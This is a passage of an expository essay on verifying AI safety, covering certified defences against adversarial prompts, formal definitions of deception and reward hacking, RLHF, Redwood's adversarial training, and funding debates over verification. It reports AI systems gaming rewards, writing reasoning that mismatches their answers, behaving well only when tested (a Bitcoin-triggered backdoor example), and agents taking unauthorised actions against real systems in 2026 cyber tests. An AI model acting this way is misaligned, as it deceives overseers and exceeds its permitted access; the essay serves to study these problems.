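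*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* takes the first approach. Its method erases parts of a prompt and filters what remains, so the filter's accuracy limits what it can guarantee. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of the harmful requests in a test set, so the method provably catches at least 92% of them even if an attacker adds text up to a set length. When set to guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it also let through 97% of harmless prompts.

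The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add text. For 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the filter has to check 21 versions. If the attacker can scatter three tokens anywhere in a prompt, bringing it to 100 tokens, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, or what the chatbot says in reply to a prompt that gets through.

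Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove something about answers that holds for every possible prompt. They wanted to stop a chatbot for medical questions, for example, from helping with tax fraud. Their system uses a large model L and a small "guide" model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The large model proposes an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x. The system accepts it only if

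L(y given x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k sets how strict the system is. If the system rejects T proposals in a row, it declines to answer. The probability that it gives the answer y is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The guide never sees the prompt, so no prompt can raise this limit.

Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, and the guide gives each a probability of 1%. Then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. If k is 4 and the system makes only one attempt, the chance of that exact answer is at most about 10⁻¹⁶, whatever the prompt. The proof holds for a large model of any size because it doesn't depend on how that model works.

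But the limit applies to each answer separately. If there are a million ways to explain tax fraud, each with a probability of up to 10⁻⁵, the limits add up to 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. In practice, Emde and colleagues certify a finite collection of off-topic answers. Stricter limits also make the system reject more good answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰.

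The guide also can't check whether an answer fits the question. The system might accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often someone should shower, because a tax adviser could sensibly say the same about filing a return. Emde and colleagues say that their method probably can't align a model and only "shushes" it.

Wadhwa and colleagues built a program that checks a model on one prompt at a time, as did Nazeri and colleagues. Nazeri and colleagues' program can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues' program can show either, but only for short answers.

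Chaudhary and colleagues give up strict proof so that they can cover many prompts at once. Their programming language lets a developer describe a large collection of prompts, such as driving scenes with different weather and manoeuvres. A program draws prompts at random, checks the model's answers, and calculates a range that contains the true success rate with, say, 95% confidence. They found that one image-interpreting model gave safe advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. Earlier researchers had used similar methods to certify fairness, reading comprehension, choice of tools and safety in long conversations.

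Proponents of testing models on random samples argue that it provides the strongest guarantee available for real products, because methods that analyse a network's interior don't scale and need access that companies don't give. But random sampling needs a great many runs to rule out rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 tests in a row, the standard formula shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.37% of the time. To show a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, it would need to pass about 3.7 million tests in a row.

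This method provides the upper limit that Goodfellow and Papernot wanted, but only for prompts drawn at random from the chosen collection, whereas an attacker will look for the worst prompt.

| Work | What the certificate guarantees | Prompts or texts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The label is correct | One text with any permitted replacements |
| Ye and colleagues | The combined classifier's label stays the same | One text with any permitted replacements |
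| *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* | The filter still flags a harmful request | One request with a limited amount of added text |
| Emde and colleagues | One particular answer is very unlikely | Every prompt |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Harmful answers have at least a certain probability | One prompt |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | The probability of passing a test lies in a certain range | One prompt |
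| Chaudhary and colleagues | The success rate lies in a certain range, with high confidence | Random prompts from a chosen collection |

### Deception, unintended goals and reward gaming

Alignment researchers worried about systems that deceive people, pursue goals nobody intended, or earn high rewards without doing what the designers wanted. None of the certificates above rules out any of these failures. Seshia and colleagues sort the properties of neural networks into eleven categories, including fairness and behaviour over time, but none is about these failures. Researchers have since proposed formal definitions of all three, but they are much harder to use in a proof than local robustness.

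In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. They use a mathematical model of agents who influence one another, and infer what an agent believes from how it acts. To prove that a chatbot never deceives anyone, a verifier would have to establish what the chatbot would have done if it had believed something else, and how its words affect the user.

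In loosely related work, Wadhwa and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People often judge a model's safety by reading this reasoning, but it was sometimes safe when the answer that followed had more than a 10% chance of failing a safety test. When two models drafted secure code in their reasoning, this happened 22% of the time for one and 49% for the other. When the models decided to refuse a request for toxic text, it happened only 5.8% and 3.0% of the time.

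These results can help anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. But a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer may be an ordinary mistake, and a deceptive model could write misleading reasoning that matches its answer.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues formally distinguish between a system that loses its skills in new surroundings and one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

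The designers can easily specify that the agent must collect the coin, but the environment assumption is hard to specify because they can include levels with the coin elsewhere only if they think of them. If they had thought of those levels, they could also have trained the agent on them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the reward a system is trained on with the true reward, which is the one its designers want it to earn. The paper calls the training reward "unhackable" if the system can never increase it while reducing the true reward. It proves that if a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the training reward is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is the same whatever the system does. If the system has a limited set of behaviours to choose from, the training reward can be unhackable even when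 both rewards depend on what the system does. But checking this requires a formula for the true reward, which is the specification that designers lack.

Local robustness is closer to this problem than to the other two. Gilmer and colleagues describe attacks on classifiers as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Reward models have the same weakness. A developer could try to prove that small changes to an answer never raise its score much, but the proof would not cover answers very different from the ones people have rated.

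Designers can rule out a trick they know about, for example by proving that a robot vacuum cleaner's control software never opens the dirt container indoors. Alignment researchers were more worried about tricks nobody had thought of.

All three definitions date from 2022 or 2023, so people who joined the field around 2018 could not have started from them. In verification, they could work on precise problems about small changes to images, but the dangers that had drawn many of them to the field still had no formal definition that a verifier could use.

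## The move to experiments on trained models

Researchers who joined the field after 2016 could start experiments without waiting for formal definitions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described safety problems they could study by experiment, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) showed how to train a system toward a goal nobody had written down. Large language models then displayed failures that earlier researchers could only reason about. This research progressed quickly and produced methods that companies use, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

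### Safety problems for machine-learning researchers

Amodei, Olah and four colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for people who already worked on machine learning, and four of the six were at Google Brain or OpenAI. They thought discussions of superintelligence often became needlessly speculative, and that it was usually more productive to discuss accidents with existing methods. They used "accident" to mean a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system does something harmful and unexpected.

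They used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but people can't check every decision.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
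- Distributional shift: habits the robot learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Each problem came with suggested experiments. In one, an agent has to move a block through a simulated room full of vases without being told to avoid them, and the layout changes each time. In another, an agent sees its reward on only 10% of its attempts, and the researcher measures whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time. A graduate student could run experiments like these with existing software, but Kumar and Fallenstein thought the proofs for their toy agent would take about four more person-years.

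In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues wrote that formal verification or practical testing of parts of a system was "likely to be valuable" against reward hacking. They also hoped that a small, highly reliable "core" agent could keep the rest of the system behaving reasonably. They praised the effort to verify the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

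"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) had made verification one of its four main areas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentioned it mostly as part of one of ten suggested remedies for reward hacking, which was one of the paper's five problems. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants helped pay for this change by supporting Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper.

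*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as still commonly cited, but argues that it does not adequately address some aspects of real accidents.

### Learning from comparisons

A year later, Christiano and Amodei helped to carry out a more ambitious version of the experiment with missing rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it or demonstrate it. Their method repeats three steps:

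1. The system acts, and a program picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to earn a high score from it.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

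e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For clips with scores of 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is about 88%. If people often choose the second clip anyway, training narrows the gap between the scores or reverses it. Chess ratings use a similar formula to predict who will win a game.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the system. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system did nearly as well as one trained on the written reward. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took about an hour or less. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

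The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Nobody had written a formula for a backflip, and it is unclear what a good formula would look like.

The results on seven Atari games were weaker. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system learned a good deal on most of them but often did worse than a system trained on the real score. In one game it never got past the first level. In another, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the score, because people rewarded partial progress.

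The experiments also showed that when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. A system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Gathering new comparisons throughout training prevented this. A researcher could find such a problem, try a remedy and measure the result without a theory of what people want, although the method gives no guarantee about behaviour that nobody has compared.

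### Experiments on language models

Language models can flatter users and give false medical advice. A system that plays Pong can game its reward, but it can't fail in these ways. Researchers can study these failures in language models by typing a question and reading the answer.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, to those of a model 100 times larger that had not had this training. The RLHF training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, along with about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Those hours amount to roughly ten person-years, half of what the seL4 team needed for its proof.

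InstructGPT also gave researchers failures to study. It sometimes ignored simple instructions, said false things or complied with harmful requests. Some customers found it much less creative than the original model, a problem OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) added two failures more directly related to the field's older worries. Models told users what they wanted to hear, and they stated a desire for power.

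Researchers could also run experiments on oversight, one of the five problems set out in 2016. OpenAI trained a model to criticise its own summaries. People who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average, and the criticisms also helped when other people had deliberately written plausible but incorrect summaries. Researchers could now measure how much a model's help improves human oversight, which earlier writers could only discuss, though the result doesn't show that people could supervise a system much more capable than themselves.

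*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same change. AI scientists had debated for years, mostly as philosophy, whether a machine could learn from examples the boundaries of what people want. Language models were now capable enough to try it.

### The argument for empirical work

Supporters of experiments on trained models first point to fast feedback. Anthropic argues that scientists and engineers rarely make fast progress without working closely with what they study. The range of possible systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore by thought alone, so theorists may spend years on problems that never arise and overlook real ones. Verification researchers also got quick feedback, since a verifier either solves a problem or doesn't, but only on networks far smaller than the ones people were worried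 about.

Researchers can also run experiments on the systems that companies build. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the usual methods of software safety engineering rely on people having explicitly programmed how the system is controlled, so developers can't depend on those methods alone for AI. Anthropic says that some safety methods work only on large models, and that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. A researcher who proves something about a small network may therefore learn little about those methods or dangers.

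Developers can also use the results of experiments on trained models immediately. OpenAI's customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the earlier models, so the company had a commercial reason to fund more work of this kind. There was no comparable market for proofs that an image classifier's label stays the same when the pixels change slightly.

Experiments may also persuade people outside the field. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, suggests that empirical work can inform decisions such as whether all developers should slow down.

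Companies that say safety research requires studying the most capable models also benefit from this argument, because it gives them a reason to build those models. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also reports a long-running dispute over whether RLHF, which makes products more valuable, was "really" safety research. Anthropic thinks it was, because later safety methods were built on it. Commercial value helps explain why this work grew, whether or not it was the best route to safety.

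Critics object that a method can pass every test and later fail, because a new model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had, or may behave well only while it appears to be under test. The companies largely concede this. Anthropic writes that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems. OpenAI warned in 2022 that most lessons from models like InstructGPT might be of little direct use if AI changes abruptly. Its later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, still favours small steps with constant testing over "working backward from hypothetical end states", but calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

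### What a clean test record shows

Even if tests resemble real use perfectly, they leave room for a surprising number of failures. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, this is close to e⁻³, or about 5%, and for any larger p it is smaller still. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. (The figure of 0.37% for 1,000 clean tests on random prompts comes from a formula that allows for error in both directions, which raises the 3 to 3.7.)

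The last column below assumes a billion uses a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. Having 3,000 failures a day may be acceptable if each is a chatbot giving a wrong date, but even one may be too many if it does irreversible harm.

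The chance of a single failure depends on how plausible different failure rates seemed before testing. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses, after n clean tests, is

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next million uses and 99.9% over the next billion. Someone with good reason, independent of the tests, to expect a low failure rate would calculate lower chances.

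These calculations also assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, which may not hold if a model misbehaves deliberately. The AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* discusses a model that waits to misbehave until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Testers can't produce a valid record that long in advance, so they would never see the failure, however many tests they ran.

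Ziegler, who led an attempt to make a language model extremely reliable, adds that a model that can't tell tests from real use could still misbehave at random, very rarely. If it misbehaved once in a million uses, it would have a 37% chance of passing a million tests. At a billion uses a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times daily.

### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

Ziegler's project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tested whether experiments could provide something close to a guarantee. Christiano, who proposed it, had earlier named adversarial training and verification as possible ways to prevent rare catastrophic failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports the project's results.

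The team's system continued stories, and any injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. The language model kept generating continuations until a classifier accepted one. Ziegler said the team deliberately chose a task without a formal specification. If they could have checked for injuries automatically, they might have been tempted to run the check far more often than anyone could consult a human judge.

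The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled examples, mostly drawn from fan fiction. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on the failures they found:

1. People wrote stories with injuries that the classifier overlooked.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and people checked whether the new versions still contained an injury.
3. People rewrote violent passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and offered replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top.

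The team could make the filter very strict with little loss of quality. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet people preferred filtered stories to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

Adversarial training made failures harder to find. The average time to find one rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The remaining failures also tended to be milder and more ambiguous.

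But the team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed, and doubling the attacker's time fell far short of that. Some months later, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough for the filter to let it through.

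Adversarial training also made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two of these both before and after the training, and one intermediate version missed three. Even with 100,000 labelled examples, there were too few misses to tell which version was best. Although the project was built around experiments, the researchers suggested that future work might use a verification technique, from research on certified robustness, to calculate an upper limit on failures.

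Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team later suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it more robust to those attacks but not to others. They also thought they should have retrained it more often and asked people to look for the most blatant failures instead of borderline ones.

The experiment is weak evidence about the limits of adversarial training, because the classifier had only 304 million parameters and many of its mistakes probably came from not understanding the story. Ziegler was more worried about a capable system that causes harm deliberately, since doing so would require a very specific series of actions. Such a system might be easier to train not to cause harm, because it would understand what it was doing, or harder, because it could recognise the training. The project shows that very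 high reliability is hard to achieve, even on a task chosen to be simple.

### Tests and interpretability in 2026

By 2026, researchers had much more capable models to test, but the results had become harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The tests revealed dangerous behaviour, but it is hard to say how the models would have acted if they had been told the truth.

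The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident in July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs, and Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. The institute said the conditions did not reflect how customers use the model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The incident therefore shows what the model can do in some circumstances, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

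A good result can be just as hard to interpret. A model that harms nobody in a test may behave equally well in real use, or it may have recognised the test, in which case the result is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by counting failures.

Looking inside a model might reveal problems that tests miss. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of networks. His *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) points to work in which Anthropic studied how Claude Sonnet recognises tests. The most effective technique was a simple one, activation steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs and observe the effect on its behaviour. Partly for this reason, Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to methods it can check against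 practical goals on current models. Such methods can add to the evidence from tests, but a partial understanding of a model can't rule out failures in the parts nobody has explained.

### Heuristic arguments

Christiano's Alignment Research Center is looking for a method between proof and testing. Its researchers want to estimate how often a model will fail by reasoning about how the model works, without having to observe a failure or prove that none can happen. They call such reasoning a heuristic argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in 2022 in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, whose title refers to presuming that two things are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

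Suppose a model causes harm only when two internal checks fail on the same input, and each check fails on one input in 10,000. The three approaches give very different answers:

- A proof that can't rule out a link between the checks has to allow for the possibility that they always fail together. It guarantees only that harm occurs on at most one input in 10,000.
- A million random tests would show about 100 failures of each check, but probably none of both at once. They would establish a limit of about three in a million.
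- A heuristic argument presumes that the checks fail independently and multiplies the two rates, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million.

The estimate can be wrong. If a phrase that appears in one input in ten million disables both checks, the true rate is about 11 times higher. Anyone who discovers the phrase can add it to the argument and correct the estimate, but nobody can be sure there isn't another such phrase.

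Heuristic arguments could avoid the main problem with compact proofs, which is that they must hold even if many small errors combine in the worst possible way. In a heuristic argument, researchers can presume that unrelated errors mostly cancel, as they usually do in practice. They could also estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in any practical number of tests.

The center also hopes to use such arguments to spot unusual behaviour. If researchers could explain why a model behaves well in training, they could check whether the same explanation holds each time people use it. If a model had behaved well only because it recognised a test, this check might reveal when it stopped behaving well, even if its answer looked harmless.

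The 2022 paper left a general method for making such estimates as an open problem. Applying one to a large model would also require finding the links that matter among billions of parameters. As with a proof, researchers would still need a specification that defines harm and assumptions about the inputs the model will meet.

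## Judgments about where effort counts most

A researcher can believe that verification is important and likely to succeed, yet have good reason to work on something else, because others may already be working on verification. The researcher is judging leverage, or how much an extra researcher or dollar would change the outcome, given what others will do anyway. Such judgments help explain why few alignment researchers worked on verifying the ordinary software around AI systems, even though engineers had already shown that they could prove properties of software.

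Leverage has four parts:

- Importance: how much harm the work would prevent if it succeeded.
- Tractability: how likely further work is to succeed.
- Neglect: how much of the work would remain undone without the extra person or money.
- Adoption in time: whether developers will use the result while it can still make a difference.

Suppose a proof would prevent a serious accident, but a university group will finish it next year anyway. A newcomer who joins the group and speeds up the proof by a month adds one month of protection, however serious the accident would have been.

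### MIRI's decision to leave verification to others

The clearest early case is the 2014 research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI. They call program verification "absolutely crucial" for designing extremely reliable programs, but leave it out of the agenda, mainly because "a vibrant community" was already studying it.

Alignment researchers looked for problems that they could make progress on immediately and that few others were working on. A solution also had to help with aligned systems in particular, and the work had to be too risky to hand over to AI.

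Verification met the condition about progress but failed the one about other researchers. It arguably failed the remaining two as well, although Soares and Fallenstein don't say so. Proof tools help anyone who wants reliable software, including people who are only trying to make AI more capable. Developers can also let an untrusted machine search for a proof, because a small program can check the result. They can't do this when designing an AI system that tolerates its designers' mistakes, which is Soares and Fallenstein's example of work that is unsafe to delegate.

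MIRI's leaders saw some use for verification. In MIRI's *conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, imagined an agent that uses whatever works for vision and movement but has a relatively small core that engineers verify rigorously. He compared this design to seL4, a verified kernel that runs alongside unverified drivers. He also thought people couldn't simply test a self-improving AI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, which makes proof more valuable.

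Engineers can use verification to build parts of an AI system that definitely satisfy a formal contract, meaning a precise requirement on what each part does. In a 2016 post on computer security and alignment, Paul Christiano said he thought that working out which contract to satisfy was relevant to alignment, but he was "less excited" about improving people's ability to prove that a system satisfies a particular one.

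For example, a company might put a small program between an AI agent and the outside world to block forbidden commands. One researcher could make it easier to prove that the program enforces its rules, while another could work out which rules would prevent a disaster. Christiano's remark is a reason to prioritise working out the rules.

### Dewey's assessment of agent design

In July 2017, Daniel Dewey published *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. He had co-written the 2015 research priorities and was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, so his opinion could affect what the field's largest funder supported.

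Dewey was assessing a programme of theoretical research, not software verification. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, list four hopes for that programme. It might produce incidentally useful insights, reduce confusion about what agents are, help people specify at least one safe agent from the ground up, or help them predict what any agent will do. None of these is a proof that a particular program meets a particular requirement, although a precise theory of agents might suggest requirements worth proving.

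| Question | Dewey's rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Will highly reliable agent design apply to early advanced AI? | 25% |
| If it matures and there is little other alignment research, will it significantly help people build aligned systems? | 20% |
| Will it do so if there is other alignment research too? | 10% |
| Is learning to reason from humans more promising? | 75% |

Dewey treated the 10% as the figure that mattered for decisions.

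He mainly doubted that complete mathematical descriptions of an ideal reasoner could be applied. He had found no case where one had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Such descriptions might take too much computation to approximate, or rely on concepts that don't fit the systems people end up building.

He was also concerned that few AI researchers supported the programme. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers. After reading the reviews, it doubted that the work would do much to reduce the risk, though some reviewers found Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper, which used a proof assistant, novel and impressive.

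He preferred the alternative of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This approach fitted existing machine learning, so he thought it would probably apply to early advanced AI.

Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some work on agent design, partly because other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it. If the work turned out to matter, a grant could make a real difference. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose. One reader disagreed, arguing that if a topic has even a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing a catastrophe, "as many as are available" should work on it.

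### How far Dewey's reasons apply to verification

Dewey's doubts about application apply much better to trained networks than to ordinary software, because verifiers could handle only networks of a few hundred units and nobody could match the inside of a large network to a formal description of an agent. For ordinary software, the proofs about the seL4 kernel and the quadcopter had already shown the doubts to be wrong.

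How formal verification compares with learning from humans also depends on what people want to prove. Developers who want a system to make good decisions can improve it with human feedback before anyone has defined a good decision. But feedback does nothing to secure the computer the system runs on. If the software that controls access to a model has a bug, a thief can copy the model however well it behaves, so developers need formal verification of that software as well as human feedback on the model.

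Lack of support among AI researchers was a smaller problem for verification. Many leading AI scientists had signed the 2015 letter, and DeepMind was starting to build its verification team.

Agent design, however, was more neglected than verification, which counted in its favour. MIRI was one of very few groups working on agent design, while university departments, chip companies and DARPA already supported verification. A funder could therefore think verification more likely to succeed and still have good reason to give the next grant to agent design.

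### Replies to Dewey

Nate Soares, a co-author of MIRI's agenda, replied that he did not expect an advanced AI system's code would have to be bug-free or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He was more concerned about mistakes that seem small early in the design but make the resulting system extremely difficult to align with its operators' intentions. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. So even at MIRI, which was associated with mathematical approaches to safety, a leading researcher was not asking for proofs about whole systems.

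Kaj Sotala suggested a closer connection with verification. When several processes share data, programmers can use temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system changes over time. They can require, for instance, that any process that requests a resource eventually gets it. This requirement doesn't cover what appears on the screen or how much memory the program uses, but it helps with the part of the design where mistakes are hardest to avoid. Sotala thought a theory of agents might provide similar requirements for part of an AI system.

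Another commenter suggested that only logic and mathematics could bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero. Dewey answered that every approach he knew of, including agent design, would "fall pretty far short of proof-strength" certainty. Agent design might allow formal arguments for some of the reasons to trust a system, but the rest would still depend on other evidence. If that is right, a proof is one piece of evidence alongside experiments and others, and its certainty on a narrow point matters less.

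Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He thought MIRI's had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing it out as code, and that many of its problems would eventually come up in MIRI's work too.

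Another objection concerned the advisers Open Philanthropy had consulted for its earlier review of MIRI, who were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. A commenter pointed out that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and that two of them worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. In reply, someone noted that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning.

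The objection also matters for verification. All four advisers co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which made the case for experiments. They may have been right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would have been.

People still disagree about Dewey's 25%. In a 2026 discussion of Richard Ngo's history of the alignment field, *What just happened?*, an early contributor to this kind of theory wrote that it has little connection to the AI systems people are now building. Ngo disagrees and still hopes to use it to align neural networks.

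### Verification as a career

In June 2020, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed formal verification among promising options it had not yet examined closely. It thought better proof assistants might help with both alignment and cybersecurity. Quinn Dougherty looked into the idea in 2021, leaving cybersecurity aside, and estimated a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that an expert in verification tools could not significantly affect the risk of an AI catastrophe.

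That leaves a chance of a quarter to a third that such an expert could make a difference, which is substantial for a problem this important. But this is the chance that a useful path exists. Any one person who follows it would be much less likely to change the outcome.

Dougherty doubted that anyone would write the specification, and also doubted that developers would use the results in time. In an imagined future, researchers find a training method in 2035 that solves the main technical problems of alignment, and companies quickly build careless versions of it into their products. In 2043, someone publishes a complete formal specification of the method and shows how to certify software against it. By then, much of the economy depends on the careless versions, and nobody acts on the paper. If the specification had appeared after one year instead of eight, a standards body could have acted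 before the products spread.

Dougherty also cited a 1995 admission by Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods. Ten years earlier, Hoare and others had predicted that programmers would welcome formal methods as programs became larger and more critical. Programs had since become both, but Hoare concluded that "the world just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" his research was supposed to solve. When software failed, it was nearly always because people had analysed the requirements or managed the project badly.

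In the 2015 agenda's terms, Hoare was saying that validity caused more trouble than verification. His evidence is old, though, and software now faces many more attackers. A bug that ordinary users almost never trigger may do little harm until an attacker looks for it, as the hackers who took over the unverified quadcopter did. Dougherty wondered whether Hoare would say the same today.

Dougherty argued that altruistic experts would have the most leverage before a market for verification existed, when they could build tools or help write the rules. Without regulation, developers would have little reason to use verification. Strict regulation would lead companies to pay for it, but people attracted by money or status would then do most of the work.

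One person who replied to Dougherty had applied machine learning to formal verification before moving to alignment. They thought most people who were worried about AI and skilled at verification would also be good enough at alignment to do more good there, though this might change if many more people joined the field. Many more have joined since 2021, so the argument is weaker now.

*Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* includes a more urgent version of this argument. One participant suggests that time may be so short that people working on software reliability unrelated to alignment need to switch to alignment. Another replies that tools for writing correct software are essential to survival, because an ordinary programming mistake in a supposedly aligned AI could kill everyone. They disagree about how important these tools are, and work on them can wait if advanced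 AI is likely to tolerate ordinary bugs, as Soares expected.

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher who had worked on formal methods in the 1990s, was much more optimistic than Dougherty. In a debate in late 2021, he argued that researchers should use formal methods to design AI systems instead of verifying finished ones. They could specify one useful safety property at a time and develop the design and its proof together. He thought two person-years of this work would be money well spent, and that companies could later adopt the design in much less time.

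His opponent thought developers would avoid anything that slowed them down while their competitors continued. He added that even formal-methods researchers say customers rarely ask for proofs until they have to, and rarely think afterwards that the money was well spent, because the product seldom looks any better. This is a serious problem for verification, because customers never see the failures that a successful proof prevents.

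### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these judgments combine. The numbers are invented and do not represent anyone's actual estimates. Suppose that someone choosing what to work on in 2017 believes the following:

- There is a 0.3 chance that people will be able to write a specification of an important safety requirement.
- If they can, there is a 0.2 chance that the tools for proving it will be ready in time.
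- If the tools are ready, there is a 0.3 chance that developers will adopt them.
- If all of this happens, there is a 0.5 chance that it would not have happened without the extra work.

The chance that the extra work makes a difference is then

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009

or slightly under 1%.

The result is most sensitive to the chance that the tools are ready, because that number is the lowest and has the most room to rise. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that AI will soon make it technically feasible to build systems that provably meet human requirements. Someone who agreed might raise this chance from 0.2 to 0.8, which would quadruple the result to 0.036.

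Others had reasons to give formal verification low priority. According to the *MIRIx Israel meeting summary*, Yoav Hollander, a pioneer of chip verification, thought it had strong limitations at every level, from a chip's smallest arithmetic components to a whole airport. He pointed out that engineers could barely prove even floating-point division correct.

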